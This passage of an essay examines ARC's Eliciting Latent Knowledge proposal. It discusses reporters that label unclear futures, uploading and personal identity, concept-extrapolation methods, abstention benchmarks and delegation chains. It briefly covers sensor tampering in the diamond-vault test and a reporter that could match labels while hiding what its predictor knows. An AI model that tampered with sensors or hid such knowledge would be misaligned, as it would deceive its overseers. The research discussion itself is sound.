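A commenter replied that not every case needs to have a correct answer. If somebody takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, the reporter can output "ambiguous". It has to identify the easy cases, solve some hard cases that have clear answers, and label the rest ambiguous. The AI can then look for a plan that gets a clear "yes". For example, someone who wants a world where nobody is burning in a volcano doesn't need to decide whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person, because the AI can steer towards a world where the volcano contains only rock.

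Another commenter thought the write-up included cases that it should have excluded from the start. If it is unclear what counts as "the vault", a reporter might have to work out that the owner really wants to know whether she will be able to spend her diamond, an inference that narrow elicitation never required.

The volcano reply is right that an AI doesn't need to classify every plan. If the AI compares a million plans and the reporter can output "yes" for only 200, the AI still has 200 to choose from. Premise 2 is hard to doubt for the word "alive" over the next day or year, because most people are clearly alive now and most of them still will be tomorrow if nothing unusual happens.

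"Able to decide" is harder to apply. If Ada takes all her advice from a machine she can't check, she keeps her authority, but nobody may know whether her wishes are free of manipulation. Some people may already be in that position. An AI that insisted on humans having clear control in every sense of the word might find few acceptable futures even for tomorrow, so its designers would have to choose which senses to require.

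Premise 2 is also weaker when applied to one person over a long period. Unless medicine improves enormously, a woman with an ordinary body will die, so every clear future that lasts long enough includes her death. Humanity may always have clear and acceptable futures even when a particular 97-year-old has none.

### Worlds too confusing to criticise

Premise 3 allows the AI to treat an unclear future as a failure. Mushroom pickers follow a similar rule when they throw away any mushroom they can't identify. Some of those mushrooms would have been good to eat, but the rule is sensible if the pickers have other food. So premise 3 doesn't require every unclear future to be bad, and one good unclear future would not refute it. ARC's claim that ambiguity means something has already gone wrong is stronger and easier to refute.

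The AI needs some rule of this kind because of an objection that Ramana Kumar raised in the comments under *ARC's first technical report*. A search for approved outcomes might end in a tampered camera, but it might also lead to deeply confusing worlds in which a human can grasp only that things look good.

An honest reporter would expose the tampered camera, but honesty doesn't help where the viewer's words no longer clearly apply.

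Suppose Ada's brother asks the same ten questions about two futures. In the ordinary one, nine answers are good and one is bad, because Ada misses lunch. In the confusing one, three answers are good and the other seven questions have no clear answer. If he chooses the future with fewer bad answers, he prefers the confusing one, which has none. If he also counts unclear answers as bad, he prefers the ordinary one, which has one bad answer instead of seven. Premise 3 is meant to block Kumar's objection by counting unclear answers as bad.

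For this to work, the people who label the training examples must not call a future good just because they can't see anything wrong with it. They also have to distinguish missing information from uncertainty about whether a word applies, because only the second is a reason to reject a future. If the AI also rejected every future that people couldn't check for themselves, the reporter would be useless.

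Kumar doubted that the two kinds of uncertainty can occur separately. If a person could make any observation, perhaps after disabling machines that filter what she sees, it is hard to see how a diamond could be unambiguously in the room yet impossible for her to find. One of ARC's researchers answered that such cases are easy to construct, and that seems right. For example, there was a definite number of birds in Ada's garden at noon yesterday, even though nobody counted them and nobody can find out now.

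People must also decide how far the strangeness has to spread before they label a future unclear. The same ARC researcher pointed out that ambiguity is a property of individual questions rather than whole worlds. If one room is normal and another is bizarre, questions about the normal room are still easy, though he added that in reality the two would be much more mixed up. If people rejected a future because of anything strange anywhere in it, an odd physics experiment on a distant moon could rule out every plan the AI had. To avoid this, they would have to reject a future only when the strangeness affected the answers about Ada.

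Disagreement between labellers creates another problem. Many of the philosophers who think that people survive uploading might label "Ada is alive" as plainly true of her upload. If a company hired only such people, its training data wouldn't show that the case was disputed. So labelling a case "unclear" requires comparing the answers of people with different views, and somebody has to choose how much disagreement is enough. One dissenter in a hundred is probably too few, because hardly anything would then count as clear.

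### Ada can only be scanned

The mushroom rule assumes there is something else to eat. Suppose Ada has an incurable disease and will be dead by morning. The hospital could record her brain with a scan that destroys it, then start an upload the next day. The AI can arrange the scan or let her die. If it lets her die, she will clearly be dead, but if it scans her, informed people will disagree about whether she is alive.

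The AI's designers might give a score of 1 to any future where she is clearly alive and 0 to everything else. They might instead give the unclear future its own score, either above or below the score for death.

| Score for an unclear future | Let her die | Scan her | What the AI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | The scan |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Letting her die |

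Designers who choose 0.5 have decided that becoming an upload is better than dying, while those who choose −0.5 have decided that it is worse, perhaps because they fear that the upload would suffer or that Ada's brother would mistake it for his sister. A score of 0 treats uploading and death as equally bad, so any other preference the AI has will break the tie. If it has even a slight preference for saving electricity, it will let Ada die, because running an upload uses electricity. Refusing to score the scan doesn't avoid the problem either, because Ada dies if the AI does nothing.

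The same problem can arise before the situation is desperate. Suppose that a year earlier, doctors had offered Ada two treatments. Surgery had a 92% chance of curing her and an 8% chance of killing her. Replacing the diseased part of her brain with tiny devices had a 90% chance of a clear cure and a 10% chance that the devices would have to take over so much of her brain that nobody could say whether she had survived.

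If *m* is the score for an unclear future, surgery has an expected score of 0.92 and the devices have 0.90 + 0.10*m*, so the devices are better whenever *m* is more than 0.2. With *m* at 0, the AI chooses surgery, accepting an 8% risk of unambiguous death to avoid a 10% risk of an unclear result. People would call that choice reckless or prudent depending on whether they believe a person survives the replacement of their neurons.

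Avoidance is neutral only in some cases. A plan with no unclear outcomes is at least as good as its rival for every *m* between 0 and 1 if its chance of keeping Ada clearly alive is no lower than the rival's total chance of clear or unclear survival. Here, surgery would meet that condition only if it always worked. When an AI can find a plan that meets the condition, people with very different views of uploading can accept its choice, provided none of them thinks an unclear future is worse than death or better than clear survival. If it can't find one, the choice may depend on what they think an upload is worth.

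A defender of avoidance can answer that the AI should leave the choice to Ada. The delegation chain allows her to name someone other than herself, so she could choose her brother, a friend or even her future upload. She wouldn't have to believe the upload was her, only that it would judge well. The reporter could tell people whether she had asked for the scan and what the hospital had told her. The AI could then follow her wishes without taking a view about uploads.

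This is a good answer if Ada is awake and has had time to think. If a stroke has left her unconscious and she never said what she wanted, somebody else must choose, or the AI must follow its designers' default. Even if she is awake, Steiner's objection applies, because her answer may depend on whether the doctor talks about waking up in a computer or about destroying her brain. The hospital could give her both descriptions, but it would still have to decide which to give first and how long to let her think.

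Ada can also choose a scan only if somebody has built a scanner. That may take years, and an AI that gives unclear futures a score of 0 has no reason to start. ARC discusses a similar case, in which a later delegate finds that the AI has no way to get food for the night and wishes the AI had acted differently. ARC wants the AI to take account of such wishes in advance, though it warns that this introduces significant complexities. An AI that did so might predict that Ada would want the scan and build the scanner while she was still healthy. It would then be helping to make an unclear future possible. To allow this, the defender has to change premise 3 so that an unclear future counts as a failure unless the person it happens to has asked for it.

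## Recognising where a concept stops applying

An AI that can recognise unclear futures can avoid them, or enter them only when asked. The argument for avoidance therefore needs a reporter that never answers "yes" in an unclear case. Developers can't show the reporter every unclear case in advance, because nobody has thought of most of them. They can only show it many ordinary cases and hope it detects when a new one is too different.

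### What factual answers leave out

Robert Miles doubts that ordinary cases can teach a machine how people would extend their concepts. In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, he argues that even a reporter with a perfect grasp of people's present concepts couldn't predict this. People revise their concepts when they meet something sufficiently new, and how they revise them depends on their values. ARC would deliberately leave those values out of the training data by training the reporter only on factual questions and leaving value judgments to people.

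*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's report, gives an example from a paragliding event where people distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Which pilots had a licence was a plain fact. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without the local licence. The group easily found a way to fit the visitor in, but they had to choose how. The visitor belonged with the licensed pilots if the distinction was meant to keep beginners out of danger, but not if it was meant to satisfy the law. The group couldn't have learned which purpose mattered more from a list of which earlier pilots had a licence.

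Miles's claim is convincing for words with open texture, though less so for a word like "gold", where chemistry may set the boundary. But avoidance only requires the reporter to notice that the visiting pilot is unlike everyone on the list, not to predict how people would classify the pilot. It is less obvious that noticing this requires any knowledge of values.

### A reporter that learns from its own answers

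The response to ARC assumes a reporter that meets two conditions. The safety condition is that, after training on error-free answers, it never wrongly says "yes". The generalisation condition is that it says "yes" in at least one case outside the *easy set*, a set of cases that people can answer perfectly by themselves. A reporter that never says "yes" would meet the first condition, and one that guesses would soon meet the second. Meeting both is much harder, because every "yes" outside the easy set then has to be correct.

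In one example, an AI translates Hungarian essays, and its users want to know which essays are about astrology. This can be hard to tell, since an essay can be about astrology without using the word. The easy set consists of the essays that use only a child's vocabulary.

1. People label the easy essays, and developers train a reporter on the labels.
2. The reporter says "yes" to an essay outside the easy set.
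3. Because every "yes" is reliable, the developers add this essay to the labelled ones.
4. They train a new predictor and reporter on the larger set, and the new reporter says "yes" to at least one more essay.

Suppose a library has 1,000 essays about astrology, but people can identify and label only 600 of them. If each round identifies at least one more, the developers will have all 1,000 after at most 400 rounds. This assumes that they can always find a predictor whose internal workings help identify the next one.

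In an infinite collection, the process might achieve very little. One commenter imagined an easy set of essays under 100,000 characters and a reporter that deletes one space from the end of an essay before classifying it. Each round extends the set to essays with one more space at the end. Every round meets the generalisation condition, but the reporter learns nothing more about astrology. One author accepted that the condition might have to require generalising to a certain share of the remaining cases instead of just one.

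Real reporters also make mistakes. If each new "yes" has a 99% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that the first hundred are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same author suggested training separate reporters on data from cameras, laser scanners and microphones, and accepting only cases where every reporter's answer is "yes". Two reporters with independent errors would both be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. This could work well against a thief who fools the camera but not the microphone. It would help less with Ada's upload, which looks like her on a screen and sounds like her through a speaker. Both reporters could make the same mistake, because neither kind of data bears on what "alive" means.

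### The mirror-imaged dog

The authors doubt that repetition could take a reporter so far. In their view, it must either extend people's concepts without limit, which involves choices that people would make by thinking about their goals, or stop at the right point. They argue that stopping at the right point also requires understanding people's values, because people have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals.

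In a hypothetical case from the comments, a robot operates on somebody's pet dog. One of its possible plans would turn the dog's body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, and even an autopsy would find nothing wrong. But many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed versions, like gloves, and a body made for one version generally can't use the other. The mirrored dog would starve because it couldn't live on any food on Earth.

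Suppose the people who labelled the training examples had never heard of handed molecules. They called dogs healthy wherever the dogs were and whichever way they faced, so the reporter has good reason to ignore position and direction. It has seen nothing to suggest that reflecting a dog is any different from turning it round. It can't learn the difference from geometry alone, because the owner of a diamond would lose nothing if it were reflected inside its vault. On this argument, the reporter would have to know what people value about dogs.

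The authors hoped to turn this into a proof that no such reporter can exist, but they found neither a proof nor a formal contradiction in the idea. They have a partly formal argument that the reporter must either stop somewhere or go on without limit, and an informal argument that neither is reasonable.

### Which replies survive

The commenter who thought the write-up should have excluded some cases also explained why those cases matter to its argument. The argument assumes that developers can always find a helpful predictor for the next case, which is a much stronger assumption once the set of cases has grown to include unclear ones. If the set contains only clear cases, the argument ends with a reporter that answers every clear question correctly, a result that is not absurd and that ARC would be delighted with.

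This reply answers the worry about extending concepts without limit, but someone still has to keep the unclear cases out of the set. People who had never heard of handed molecules would not have thought to exclude the mirrored dog.

Other commenters argued that repetition can't create information. A later reporter may learn more about the world from new recordings, but it can't learn more about what people meant by their labels from its own earlier answers. The reply accepts this and leaves open how much information the original labels contain. Repetition might only be a slow way of working out what those labels already imply.

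A related suggestion was to set repetition aside and compare two possible situations. In one, the people who labelled Ada's ordinary days call her alive because her body works, and in the other they call her alive because her mind continues. The labels are identical, but the answer about her upload should differ, so a reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to withhold it in both. One author replied that this reasoning would rule out all learning from examples, since any collection of cat and dog photographs also fits some bizarre, unintended rule. That objection is fair if the reporter has to consider every conceivable rule. It could consider only the rules that people might take seriously, but then it needs a way to identify them.

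Another commenter expected the process to stop at a set larger than the easy set but still safe, because some new cases are plainly fine. That set would include anything that follows logically from the labelled cases. This seems right, but it doesn't show how the reporter would recognise the edge of the set. The paraglider example has the same problem. If every earlier pilot had either both a licence and experience or neither, a reporter could refuse to judge a pilot who had only one. But if all the beginners so far were called John, Sarah or Kelly, a beginner called Maria would also be new. The reporter needs some reason to treat experience as important and first names as irrelevant.

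To approve the mirrored diamond and reject the mirrored dog, the reporter must know what matters about each of them. An AI that only wants to avoid unclear futures can reject both, though this rules out one harmless plan. One objection is that banning mirror images would lead to another transformation nobody had thought of, and any list of bans has this problem. The AI also can't reject everything new, because every future is new in some way, even if only in its date.

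The reporter needs some idea of which differences could matter to people. That is knowledge about values, but much less than the paper requires. The reporter could know that Ada's brother cares about both her body and her mind without knowing which he would choose if the two were separated.

The reporter could also get this knowledge from the predictor instead of the labels. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour well probably represents a lot about what people want, and it could forecast both the dog's death and the owner's distress. "Will the dog be able to eat?" is a clear question, and a truthful answer would expose the plan. But the developers reward the reporter only for matching people's labels, and it could do that equally well while ignoring everything the predictor represents about values. Miles is probably right that factual labels alone can't determine how people will extend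 their concepts, but nobody has shown that a machine can't learn when a concept stops applying.

### Finding rival concepts before choosing one

The primer *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines its title term as extending a concept to a new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. In its hypothetical example, a police AI has learned the old definition of death, under which a person is dead when their heart stops, so it would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The primer explains why an AI would need concept extrapolation but gives little detail on how to achieve it, beyond continuing to train on new data. It also doesn't specify which part of a concept's meaning to preserve when the parts conflict.

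Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tested a method that puts off choosing between possible meanings of a label. It trains several classifiers at once to match people's labels on familiar examples. On new, unlabelled examples, it pushes them to disagree confidently where they already disagree most. If water birds nearly always appear over water in the training photographs, one classifier may learn to recognise the bird and another the background. A person can then look at a few new photographs and pick the classifier that learned what she meant.

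The researchers trained ACE on a standard set of bird photographs, labelling only the birds. A few training examples broke the usual pairing of bird and background. ACE identified the bird correctly in 92.8% of test photographs and the background in 90.7%, compared with 84.7% and 63.1% for ordinary training. On the hardest combination of bird and background, it identified the bird correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ordinary training. But the researchers had to specify the minimum share of new cases in which the two concepts would disagree. They set it at a half for these results. When they set it at a tenth, accuracy fell to 74.0% for backgrounds and 53.9% for the hardest combination. They can estimate a suitable minimum during training, but they call their rule for this somewhat ad hoc.

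The researchers also tried ACE on "Diamond in a Vault", a test in which sensors report that a diamond is safe and some of the reports are fake. ACE's AUROC score for telling real successes from fake ones was within a percentage point of the best method's 0.985. However, the researchers relied on knowing how the diamond being safe and the sensors reporting it safe could differ. Nobody in the test tampers with the sensors while the diamond is safe, so whenever the classifiers disagree, the one that answers "no" must be tracking the diamond. We have no such rule for deciding whether "alive" applies to the body or the mind when the two are separated.

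If the AI only has to avoid unclear cases, nobody needs to pick a classifier, because the AI could treat any disagreement between them as a sign that a case is unclear. This method would look for rival readings of a word, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual causes inside a model. The method would need unlabelled examples of transformed people, which the predictor's forecasts might supply. Daniels and colleagues warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about features unrelated to the intended concept. For example, two classifiers might disagree about people with unusual haircuts but agree that the upload is alive.

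### How often language models decline to answer

Researchers have tested far more often whether language models say that a question has no definite answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that no model should answer definitively. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Others rest on a false assumption or concern a matter of opinion. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and scored almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

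Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two of the models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. They often invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning had expressed uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. A reporter is supposed to reveal this kind of latent knowledge.

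*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found a similar gap using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most of the ten models tested often recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear questions. When simply asked the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models most inclined to ask what the user meant did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to ask.

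Developers could have a reporter check for ambiguity before every answer, but *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) warns that directly asking even strong models whether a question is ambiguous is unreliable. It also criticises the common alternative of collecting many answers and measuring how much they vary, because answers can also vary when a model is ignorant. A reporter's answers about whether Ada is alive might vary because it can't tell whether her heart is beating, or because it knows everything about her but can't tell whether "alive" applies. Only in the second case is the concept unclear. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) reports better detection from making small changes to the question, although one version relies on hand-written rules for English and the other needs access to the model's internals.

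Training can make a large difference. Arena, which compares AI models, reports results from BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. Across 88 model configurations, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, while the best models from OpenAI and Google reached 48%. For several model families, allowing more reasoning made the results worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers, but the gaps are too large for this to explain much. Newer models have replaced many of those in all these tests and may do better.

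*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reward a model for giving up. The obvious scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for "I don't know". If the reward for "I don't know" is 0.8, guessing has a higher expected reward only when the model has more than an 80% chance of being right. This in-between reward resembles the score *m* that designers might give to an unclear future, and it can cause problems in training. In a maze with a safe square near the start, a reward of 0.3 or more for the safe square soon led the program to give up on the goal altogether, like the perfectly safe reporter that rejects everything.

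The researchers then used a different training objective that still pushes the model to solve problems. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another way to get models to decline questions with missing information.

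These results are encouraging, but a computer can check the answer to a contest problem. Once Ada's upload is running, nobody can check "Ada is alive" in the same way. Developers would have to reward the answer "unclear", which means deciding beforehand which training cases deserve it.

The tests also provide little evidence about how models handle ordinary words in new circumstances. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity, where someone has to choose between separate meanings. The question about Annie is ambiguous, and naming a film resolves it. The question about the dog's medicine lacks a fact that someone could find by weighing the dog. None of these tests is designed to give a model every relevant fact about a new kind of case and check whether it notices that a familiar word no longer clearly applies.

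### What models say about survival

The closest thing to such a test is asking models the PhilPapers survey questions. In the informal *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, one model chose a psychological account of personal identity and said that a person survives teletransportation. Philosophers are almost evenly divided about that case, so a reporter that gave the same answer about Ada would be taking a side. But the survey format encourages models to pick a side, so this result doesn't show that the model would have missed the disagreement if asked about it.

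Models may also be poor at estimating how much people disagree. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 real philosophers and asked them to answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher would. The real answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated ones. The models tended to give specialists the stereotypical views of their field. The comparison is rough because the real philosophers had answered only about a fifth of the questions. The averages also cover every branch of philosophy, not uploading in particular. But Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that when the philosopher David Freeborn gave models the survey directly, they too often agreed with one another on questions where philosophers disagreed.

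This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace a varied group of human labellers with a varied group of models. The models might agree that Ada is alive, and the developers would then label a disputed case as clear.

A better test would describe cases such as uploading, slow neuron replacement and a brain-dead patient with a working hypothalamus, supply all the known facts, and record how informed people judge each case. Researchers could then check whether a model answers "unclear" where people disagree and "yes" or "no" where they agree. Even a very good score might not be enough if an AI uses the model to search through many plans, because a large search is likely to find some of the model's rare mistakes.

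## People who choose to be transformed

Even if a reporter recognised every unclear case, the AI couldn't always avoid unclear futures, because Ada might ask for one. Suppose she is seventy and healthy, and after years of thought she wants her brain scanned so that she can live as an upload. If unclear futures count as failures only when the person affected hasn't asked for them, the AI is allowed to help her. But the delegation chain would then have to continue through someone many informed people would not call Ada.

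### Trusting the next judge

The chain can continue because nobody in it has to decide whether the next delegate is the same person. ARC tells Ada to pick "whoever's decisions I most trust", and she may be able to decide whether she trusts a candidate to judge next even when there is no answer to whether that candidate is still Ada. She might believe that the scan will kill her and still name the upload, much as people name an executor in a will. She might also be sure she will survive an operation but refuse to name the woman who wakes up, because the surgeons will have changed what she wants.

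Parfit's view that identity isn't what matters in survival fits well with this, but the chain doesn't depend on his view, because someone who cares a lot about identity can still choose a good judge.

Trust determines who decides, but not whom the AI must protect. If the clinic can scan Ada without harming her, and she names the upload as her delegate, the AI can tell whose judgment to follow but not whether switching off the upload would violate its instruction to keep Ada alive.

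Ada can also trust the wrong person. *3 uploading* warns against assuming that humans are automatically aligned with human values, and a faithful scan would copy Ada's vices along with her virtues. If she picks the most impressive of a million candidates as her delegate, she has probably overrated that person. ARC suggests that when she suspects this, she could name a probability distribution over delegates instead of one person. For example, she could choose at random among the thousand candidates she trusts most, so that one misjudgment would matter less.

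### What Ada has to be told

To choose sensibly, Ada needs to know what happened to each candidate. She might ask whether the scan was complete, whether anyone edited the file, and who can pause the upload. She could also ask the AI to predict how the upload would answer questions. ARC suggests that two AI systems might debate which candidate deserves her trust, and each would have to support its forecasts with the reporter's answers. Most of these questions have clear answers even if the upload's identity is unclear.

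But the answers help only if Ada understands them. She knows what deleting a year of memories means, but she may have no words for what happens to a mind during its hundredth upgrade, so she couldn't ask a narrow question about it. If she delegated straight to the woman who had been through all hundred, she would be choosing almost blindly.

Small steps help with this, because if each version of Ada judges only the next upgrade, the previous ones may have given her the concepts she needs. But smaller steps also mean more of them, which gives her more chances to make a mistake. She can also wait. ARC notes that she might usually prefer to think longer before delegating, even if she suspects that someone else is wiser.

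### Mistakes that add up

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, and the steps are independent. The chance that 100 steps all go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the risk at each step is 0.1%, the chance rises to about 90%. Ten years of daily choices make about 3,650 steps, and the risk at each step would have to be about one in 35,000 for a 90% chance of no mistakes.

As ARC points out, people already run this risk in ordinary life, and they can be as cautious with an AI's help as they were without it.

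The comparison is fair, but ordinary life also gives people chances to recover. Suppose each step still has a 1% chance of going wrong, but a delegate who has gone wrong has a 20% chance of being followed by one who puts things right. In a long chain, the share of delegates who have gone wrong settles at 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%. If the chance of recovery is only 0.1%, the share is about 91%.

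Transformation can make it harder to recover from a mistake. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) advise against making many permanent choices early, especially changes that could accidentally remove the desire to reverse them. If Ada gets an implant that makes her approve of it, each later version of her may trust a successor who also approves of it.

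Wei Dai raises a different doubt in a comment on Christiano's essay *decoupling deliberation from competition*. He asks whether people have reasoned as well as they have only because of competition. In his account, Enlightenment habits of thought spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or raise their living standards. A community that an AI kept safe and well fed might drift into bad reasoning, with no rivals to expose it. Conquest is a poor test of judgment, since a society can win a war for reasons unrelated to how well it thinks. But the objection weakens ARC's comparison, because a protective AI would remove some of the pressures that correct people's mistakes in ordinary life.

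### A slightly different atmosphere

The calculations assume that a mistake happens at a particular step. But in ARC's example of air that slowly drives people mad, no single step looks wrong. People feel fine at first, and an outsider might not notice anything later either, because the air's eventual effects are subtle and far removed from anything familiar.

Suppose Ada lives in such air. Each day she looks at a forecast of the next day's Ada and sees a woman who is well fed, cheerful and about as sensible as she is. Every forecast passes this test, and asking more careful questions about the next day wouldn't help.

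ARC expects the AI only to keep people close to familiar conditions, not to work out why the new air is harmful. If the AI is unsure, it could shield them from some changes or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. This advice is sensible for air, because everyone knows what normal air is, but it is harder to apply to an upload, since no earlier human has lived as one. A simulated body in a simulated flat might be the closest match to familiar conditions, but the engineers will have left something out, perhaps some hormones, and nobody knows which omissions would affect her judgment after forty years.

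An upload allows one check that a living brain doesn't. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a digital mind could observe the effects of later changes and approve or veto them. If technicians started a forty-year-old copy of Ada, the copy could compare the present Ada with herself and might notice a drift that no daily comparison had revealed. But the copy might also veto improvements she didn't understand, as a twelve-year-old might veto the adult she will become. And once awake, the copy might not want the technicians to switch her off again.

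### Very alien humans

A commenter on *ARC's first technical report* questioned whether the AI could predict these delegates. An AI competing for power only needs to forecast likely futures, but the chain of delegates might lead to a person in an unlikely and very strange one. Christiano answered that he imagined delegating to people very similar to those who will actually exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them. "I'm scared about very alien humans for a bunch of reasons," he wrote. They would be hard for the AI to reason about and might behave strangely. They would also be harder to satisfy with "corrigible" strategies, in which an AI stays open to correction.

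This answer works if the people who will actually exist are like people today. If Ada and her neighbours choose to become very strange, a delegate can resemble those future people or people today, but not both.

Christiano also conceded a problem that is especially serious for people who have chosen transformation. A later delegate may conclude that something in her past was a mistake. The AI uses such judgments to choose what to do today, so if she reports the mistake, the AI may choose a future in which she never exists. For example, Ada's upload might come to think that nobody should have scanned Ada. Admitting this could prevent the upload from ever existing, so she has a selfish reason to call the scan a success. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this.

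### How much influence waiting costs

Ada could avoid many of these problems by staying as she is until people understand uploading better. This is a good plan if she loses little influence over the future by waiting. ARC's plan relies on a version of this assumption, which Christiano (2019) states in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence.

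If this is true, Ada can leave hard questions to later people, and her AI can refuse unclear futures without falling behind. If it is false, her community's share of resources shrinks with every year of reflection. Suppose her community and its rivals start with equal resources, and the rivals' resources grow by 10% a year while her community's grow by 9%. After 100 years her community has about 29% of the total, and after 500 years about 1%.

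Some people want to wait much longer than that. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects statements about the philosopher Will MacAskill's proposal that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero and then spend perhaps 10,000 years working out what is valuable. MacAskill compares this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. At the growth rates above, Ada's community would have essentially no influence left after 10,000 years, so the proposal can work only if there are no faster-growing rivals or if an agreement binds them.

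Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, thinks people overrate the value of keeping options open. He argues that if careful and open-minded people end up in charge, they will already have avoided most bad futures. He worries more that things will pass a point of no return before such people are in charge.

MacAskill also expects people to change during this period. He imagines a civilisation with vastly more intelligence than ours, and says higher IQs would be strictly good if everything else stayed equal. Ada's upgrade left her bored with gardening and less interested in her brother, which shows how hard it may be to keep everything else equal.

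### Rivals who upload first

Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than brains. If a rival community uploaded itself and ran at a thousand times normal speed, each member would do about 2.7 years of thinking every day.

Ada's AI may be able to stay neutral on whether people survive uploading, because it too can run on fast computers and gather resources while she thinks at her usual speed. Christiano has in mind broad instructions such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Ada doesn't need to understand each business deal, just as most shareholders don't.

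Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands her goals and pursues them with superhuman planning, especially when unaligned AIs are ready to exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that he meant the preferences people would have on reflection. For example, a user who wants to be in control may be unable to tell whether she is in control of a complicated situation, so her wish can't depend only on what she can recognise now.

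That makes the AI more competitive, but it also makes neutrality harder. The AI would have to predict which kind of control Ada would care about most after reflecting, because the race forces it to act before she has reflected. It can ask her more often if the race is slow, but in a close race I think it would have to make the judgment itself.

The race may also push Ada into uploading. In a reply under *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, Christiano says people should decide when and how AI takes part in their moral development, instead of accepting whatever they need to stay competitive. The same concern applies to uploading. If Ada uploads only because her rivals have, she may have consented without deciding that it was a good idea.

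### Digital people outside the chain

Suppose a company has made 999,000 uploads from volunteers Ada has never met. The uploads ask her AI for money and for protection against deletion. None of them belongs to her chain, and her later delegates might take centuries to decide what anyone owes them.

The AI could leave many of their claims undecided. It could avoid creating such minds itself and save any that it would otherwise have to delete. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something similar for early AI systems whose potential gives them a claim to compensation. If people preserve those systems' saved states, they can deal with urgent safety problems now and compensate the systems later.

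But a policy of saving everyone isn't neutral if the uploads are people who want to keep running. Pausing Ada's brother for two centuries against his will would be a serious wrong, even if he woke up unharmed. Dividing money is also a problem. A fund that pays 1,000 humans £20,000 a year each would pay everyone only £20 if the uploads had equal claims. That could leave the humans unable to buy food, but paying the uploads nothing would treat their claims as weaker. Shulman and Bostrom point out that paying according to need could favour digital minds even more, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

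They also describe a possible compromise for a very rich future. If digital minds that gain far more from resources than humans do received 99.99% of everything and humans received 0.01%, both might do extremely well because the total would be so large. This could make the conflict much less severe one day, but it doesn't help an AI that has to divide £20 million this year.

### When part of a group refuses

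ARC describes the chain for one person and says the discussion applies almost word for word to a group. Suppose 100 people share an AI, 40 of them upload, and the other 60 believe those 40 are dead.

The group could prepare for this by giving each member a hundredth of its resources and votes, and letting each name a successor. The uploads would then inherit their shares as named successors, whether or not they were the same people as the original members. MacAskill considers a much larger version, in which ten billion people divide the universe equally and then trade. He thinks this could turn out well, but worries that many people would fail to find the right moral view, if there is one.

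Shares work only for things that people can divide, and the AI has to either let the clinic operate or stop it. The 60 tell the AI that the clinic is killing their friends and that the AI must keep people alive, while the 40 say that closing the clinic would take away their control. Letting each adult decide for herself seems the better rule to me, and it doesn't require a theory of identity. But it puts consent above the preservation of life, and the 60 may reject that, as many opponents of assisted dying do. The group also has to agree on its rules before anyone uploads, because otherwise the members must first decide whether the uploads may vote on them.

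### Forbidding, reversing or deciding

A society could ban transformation temporarily. People could then study uploads before anyone depended on the result, and later generations could still lift the ban. But those who died in the meantime would lose their only chance, including Ada in the case where her disease will kill her by morning. The society would also lose influence if its rivals didn't observe the ban. Enforcement could reduce people's privacy. Bostrom and Shulman think society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Someone would also have to decide which treatments to forbid. A hearing aid would presumably be allowed and a complete upload forbidden, but a device that replaces 5% of a damaged brain might be classed as either.

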